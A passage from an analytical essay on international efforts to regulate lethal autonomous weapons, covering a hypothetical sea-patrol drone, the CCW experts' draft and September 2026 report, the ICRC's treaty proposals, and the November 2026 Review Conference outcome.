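Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine or be able to stop it. A defibrillator could satisfy both if it responds properly to dangerous heart rhythms and the physician understands the settings they chose. An officer's approval of a strike may satisfy neither if the officer has not seen the evidence.

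### A drone over an empty stretch of sea

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a square of sea, 10 kilometers on each side, for one hour. The drone has no radio link and may attack only one class of enemy missile boat. It shuts itself down when the hour ends or if it leaves the square. A patrol aircraft has just confirmed that the square contains no civilian vessels.

The commander has a reason to attack the missile boats, but there could also be reasons to hold fire. A vessel might turn out to be a ferry, or a missile boat's crew might be surrendering or rescuing people from the water. The drone can tell a missile boat from a ferry if the target profile is distinctive, but it probably can't recognize a surrender, so it fails the tracking condition on a strict reading. On a looser reading, the whole operation, including the patrol aircraft and the commander, would have to respond well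 enough to the reasons that are likely to arise. The drone might pass that test if civilians stay out of the square.

To be sure that they will, the commander needs to know about vessels outside it too. A fishing boat traveling at 10 knots covers about 18.5 kilometers in an hour, so any boat within that distance could arrive before the drone shuts down. If L is the length of the square's side, v is the boat's speed and t is the time limit, the area the commander must check is

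A = L² + 4Lvt + π(vt)².

The three terms are the areas of the square, a strip along each side, and a quarter-circle at each corner. For a half-hour search, the total is about 740 square kilometers. It rises to about 1,900 for one hour and 43,000 for six hours, although the drone searches the same 100 square kilometers each time. A short time limit therefore greatly reduces how much the commander has to find out.

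The tracing condition requires someone to understand how the drone recognizes missile boats, how often it makes mistakes in rough seas and what other vessels sail in those waters. If only the engineers know the software and only the commander knows the shipping, there may be no one who understands the attack well enough. A commander who has studied the test results, set the limits and accepted responsibility for mistakes would probably meet the condition.

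The account does not specify how reliably a machine must respond to reasons, and people disagree about which reasons matter. The drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia may have responded well to its planners' wish to hit a gas station. It fails the tracking condition only because the condition concerns moral reasons, including the claims of the people nearby. Governments would have to agree on at least some of these moral reasons before using the account as a legal test.

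### What the experts drafted

Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on possible rules, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. An earlier round of talks had produced a recommendation to limit targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. In den Bosch's group worked from a shared draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, shows how detailed that draft had become before the final sessions. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

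The December draft would have states restrict the types of target, the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. Under the draft, states should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. Limiting the number of attacks is useful even if it doesn't make the weapon more accurate, because each additional attack raises the chance of at least one error.

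The draft is firmer on predictability. It prohibits using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. But it says only that states "should" take most of the practical measures, including the limits on time and area. It also says they should ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the attack, without a person's involvement.

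On intervention, the draft calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. It therefore does not require a human on the loop. The drone over the sea would comply because it shuts itself down after an hour, even though nobody could call it back before then.

The draft rules out transferring responsibility to machines. States must ensure that individuals are accountable, and must have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. They should also provide understandable controls, guidance and training. Stop Killer Robots welcomed these measures because users need to understand how a weapon works. But the draft does not expressly require weapons to record why they selected a target, or states to show victims the findings of an investigation. In January, Acheson (2026) noted in *GGE Informal Consultations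 Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability from earlier agreements was missing.

### What the experts agreed to in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. The agreement covered a text "defining" these weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In den Bosch called the description a "working characterization" and explained it just before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. It depends on what a weapon can do, not on what engineers designed it for. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count even when its crew has chosen semi-automatic mode.

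In den Bosch also explained the exception for a "specific group of targets" much as the Pentagon's directive defines its similar term. Planners must have identified the group themselves, not just a class of target. By that standard, a drone that selects any propane tank it finds at a gas station would probably count as autonomous.

Other parts of the text became weaker. A week later, delegates discussed the report at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, which takes place every five years. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, they describe what remained and what was missing.

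| Subject | December 2025 draft | Delegates on the September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Practical limits | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Some measures remain, but Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on control |
| Predictability | No use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects | People must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects |
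| Self-modification | No significant change to mission parameters without a person | France listed limits on this as missing |
| Modified weapons | A new review if changes significantly affect targeting or effects | France listed this as missing, and the United States wanted more time |
| Testing | Realistic simulations of operational use | France listed the technical details of testing as missing |
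| Accountability | Individual accountability and internal investigations | General measures remain, but France listed practical implementation as missing |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Panama listed ethical considerations as missing |

The new wording on control is ambiguous, because "human" may describe only the judgment and not the control. Leaving out reviews of modified weapons is a more serious problem, because an army could change a drone's software long after lawyers had approved the drone.

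Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought "at last minute". The late changes may have removed a limit on self-modification. On the afternoon before the adoption, Türkiye was still explaining how it interpreted a paragraph that appears to have concerned mission parameters. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the September report "heavily watered-down" and blames those two countries. The American delegate called it a significant accomplishment but said some issues needed more time.

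### What the Red Cross wants

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people. It defines unpredictable weapons as those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons and the duration, area and scale of their use. It would also prohibit their use where civilians are present and require human supervision with a chance to intervene.

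The ICRC supports a ban on unpredictable weapons because it believes the user must judge every possible strike in advance, which is impossible if they can't foresee the weapon's behavior. It supports a ban on targeting people partly because a fighter who surrenders or collapses gains protection at once, and a sensor may not detect the change. Its ethical objection is that replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software undermines human dignity and moral responsibility.

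In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asks states to restrict the remaining weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. This wording is narrower than the December draft's "military objects". It would allow an attack on a warship but not on a gas station that supplies an army.

The December draft prohibited attacks on civilians but had no specific ban on weapons that target people. After the Review Conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on December 3, 2026, called on governments to "revisit" such a ban. Its main reason is the delegation objection, that machines should not decide who lives or dies.

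But the proposed line between people and objects is hard to defend on grounds of dignity alone. An autonomous weapon that sinks a warship may kill 200 sailors, none of whom a human selected. If dignity requires a human decision about each person, it is unclear why the sailors should have less protection than a lone soldier on a beach. The better argument is practical, since sensors recognize warships more reliably than combatants. The ban would also prevent armies from using weapons like the quadcopters reportedly released near Bakhmut.

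### Does existing law suffice?

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that the laws of war already apply fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States also emphasizes existing law, but it wants experts to explain in more detail how that law applies, and it wants governments to exchange information about their practices voluntarily. According to JURIST, the United States favored voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions at the Review Conference.

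This position has considerable merit. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the person using a weapon, whatever technology it contains. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded market without being able to direct it at a lawful target breaks existing law. A treaty could also ban a weapon that would have killed fewer civilians than the alternative, and its members might struggle to change the ban as the technology improved.

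Existing law sets few exact limits for commanders. It requires "feasible" precautions but doesn't specify how long a drone may search, how recent its data must be, or whether anyone must be able to recall it. Governments can set very different limits and still claim to follow the same law. The law also doesn't generally forbid machines from selecting and killing enemy soldiers, so people who object to that practice need a new rule.

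States at the talks also disagreed about what existing law requires. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said it would interpret every "must" in the September text according to its own obligations, and did not accept that these passages described customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States has not joined the protocol either. Some of the duties that Russia and the United States consider sufficient may therefore differ from country to country.

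Governments have options short of a treaty, as Transformer's article points out. They could agree on testing standards or time limits without making them binding, and Switzerland is open to combining binding and non-binding rules. Voluntary standards would be easier to update than a treaty, but a government could abandon them during a war without breaking any promise.

### Would a ban bind only those who obey it?

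Some governments fear that a treaty would restrain careful states while their enemies kept the weapons. When the United States and China declined to back a non-binding statement on military AI at a meeting in Spain, the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by keeping the weapon, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither had it.

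A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ in their software, and an army could switch on autonomous targeting with an update after the inspectors left. Ukraine found evidence of autonomous targeting in Russian drones only because some of them failed to explode.

Past weapons treaties have had mixed results. The United States, Russia and China all accepted a 1995 CCW protocol against blinding lasers, which was adopted before such lasers came into wide use. All three stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which other governments negotiated outside the CCW. The landmine treaty changed the conduct of states that joined, which have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that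 they were leaving the treaty. Autonomous weapons are more like mines than blinding lasers because armies already find them useful.

The fear of disadvantage is therefore a serious objection to a total ban on autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to some of the proposed limits. An unpredictable drone may attack its own side, and a commander has good reason to want a drone to shut down if it leaves the search area. Testing, training and target information marked with its date also help an army hit its intended targets. The ban on targeting people would put armies at a greater disadvantage, since autonomous drones can hunt soldiers where jamming stops a remote pilot from doing so. Governments that support this ban must be willing to accept that disadvantage even if Russia doesn't join them.

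### The Review Conference of November 2026

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, including 66 CCW members. Halfway through the Review Conference, it published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes these 98 as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument, a looser standard than firm support. The count still suggests that a large majority of governments did not oppose a treaty.

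Russia disrupted the opening day by blocking the agenda. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported finishing within a year. Løvold describes how the wording changed as supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".
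2. On Friday afternoon, a new text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
3. Overnight, this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
5. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

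Members gave the experts a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

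The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument, which is more than they had before. But any member, including Russia and the United States, can still block the result, and can also block a later attempt to make it binding. Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could negotiate a treaty among willing governments, as states did for landmines, or use the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions generally aren't binding. The United States and Russia have opposed resolutions there too, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. South Africa and India, which disagree about how soon to negotiate, both warned in September against moving the talks, because separate forums could produce competing rules. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, but the countries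 with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

### What the talks have settled

Governments have agreed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that machines can't take over human responsibility. In the September report, they also accepted that people must be able to understand how such a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. A commander who launched a weapon without trying to understand it would be ignoring a standard that Russia and the United States both endorsed.

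The countries in the talks have not agreed on how much a commander must know. They have set no numerical limits on how old target data may be, how many errors are acceptable or how long a weapon may search. Türkiye stated that the September text doesn't require constant direct human control, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. The countries also haven't decided whether anyone must be able to stop an attack after launch, or whether the weapon may target people.

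Members have also not agreed to preserve a weapon's images and classifications, or to let outsiders examine them. They accept that people remain responsible, but have not agreed how to identify who should answer for a death to which engineers, commanders and officials each contributed. For now, one army could send a drone to search an empty square of sea for an hour, another could let the same kind of drone search for six hours without checking for approaching boats, and both could claim to have exercised the control that the context required.
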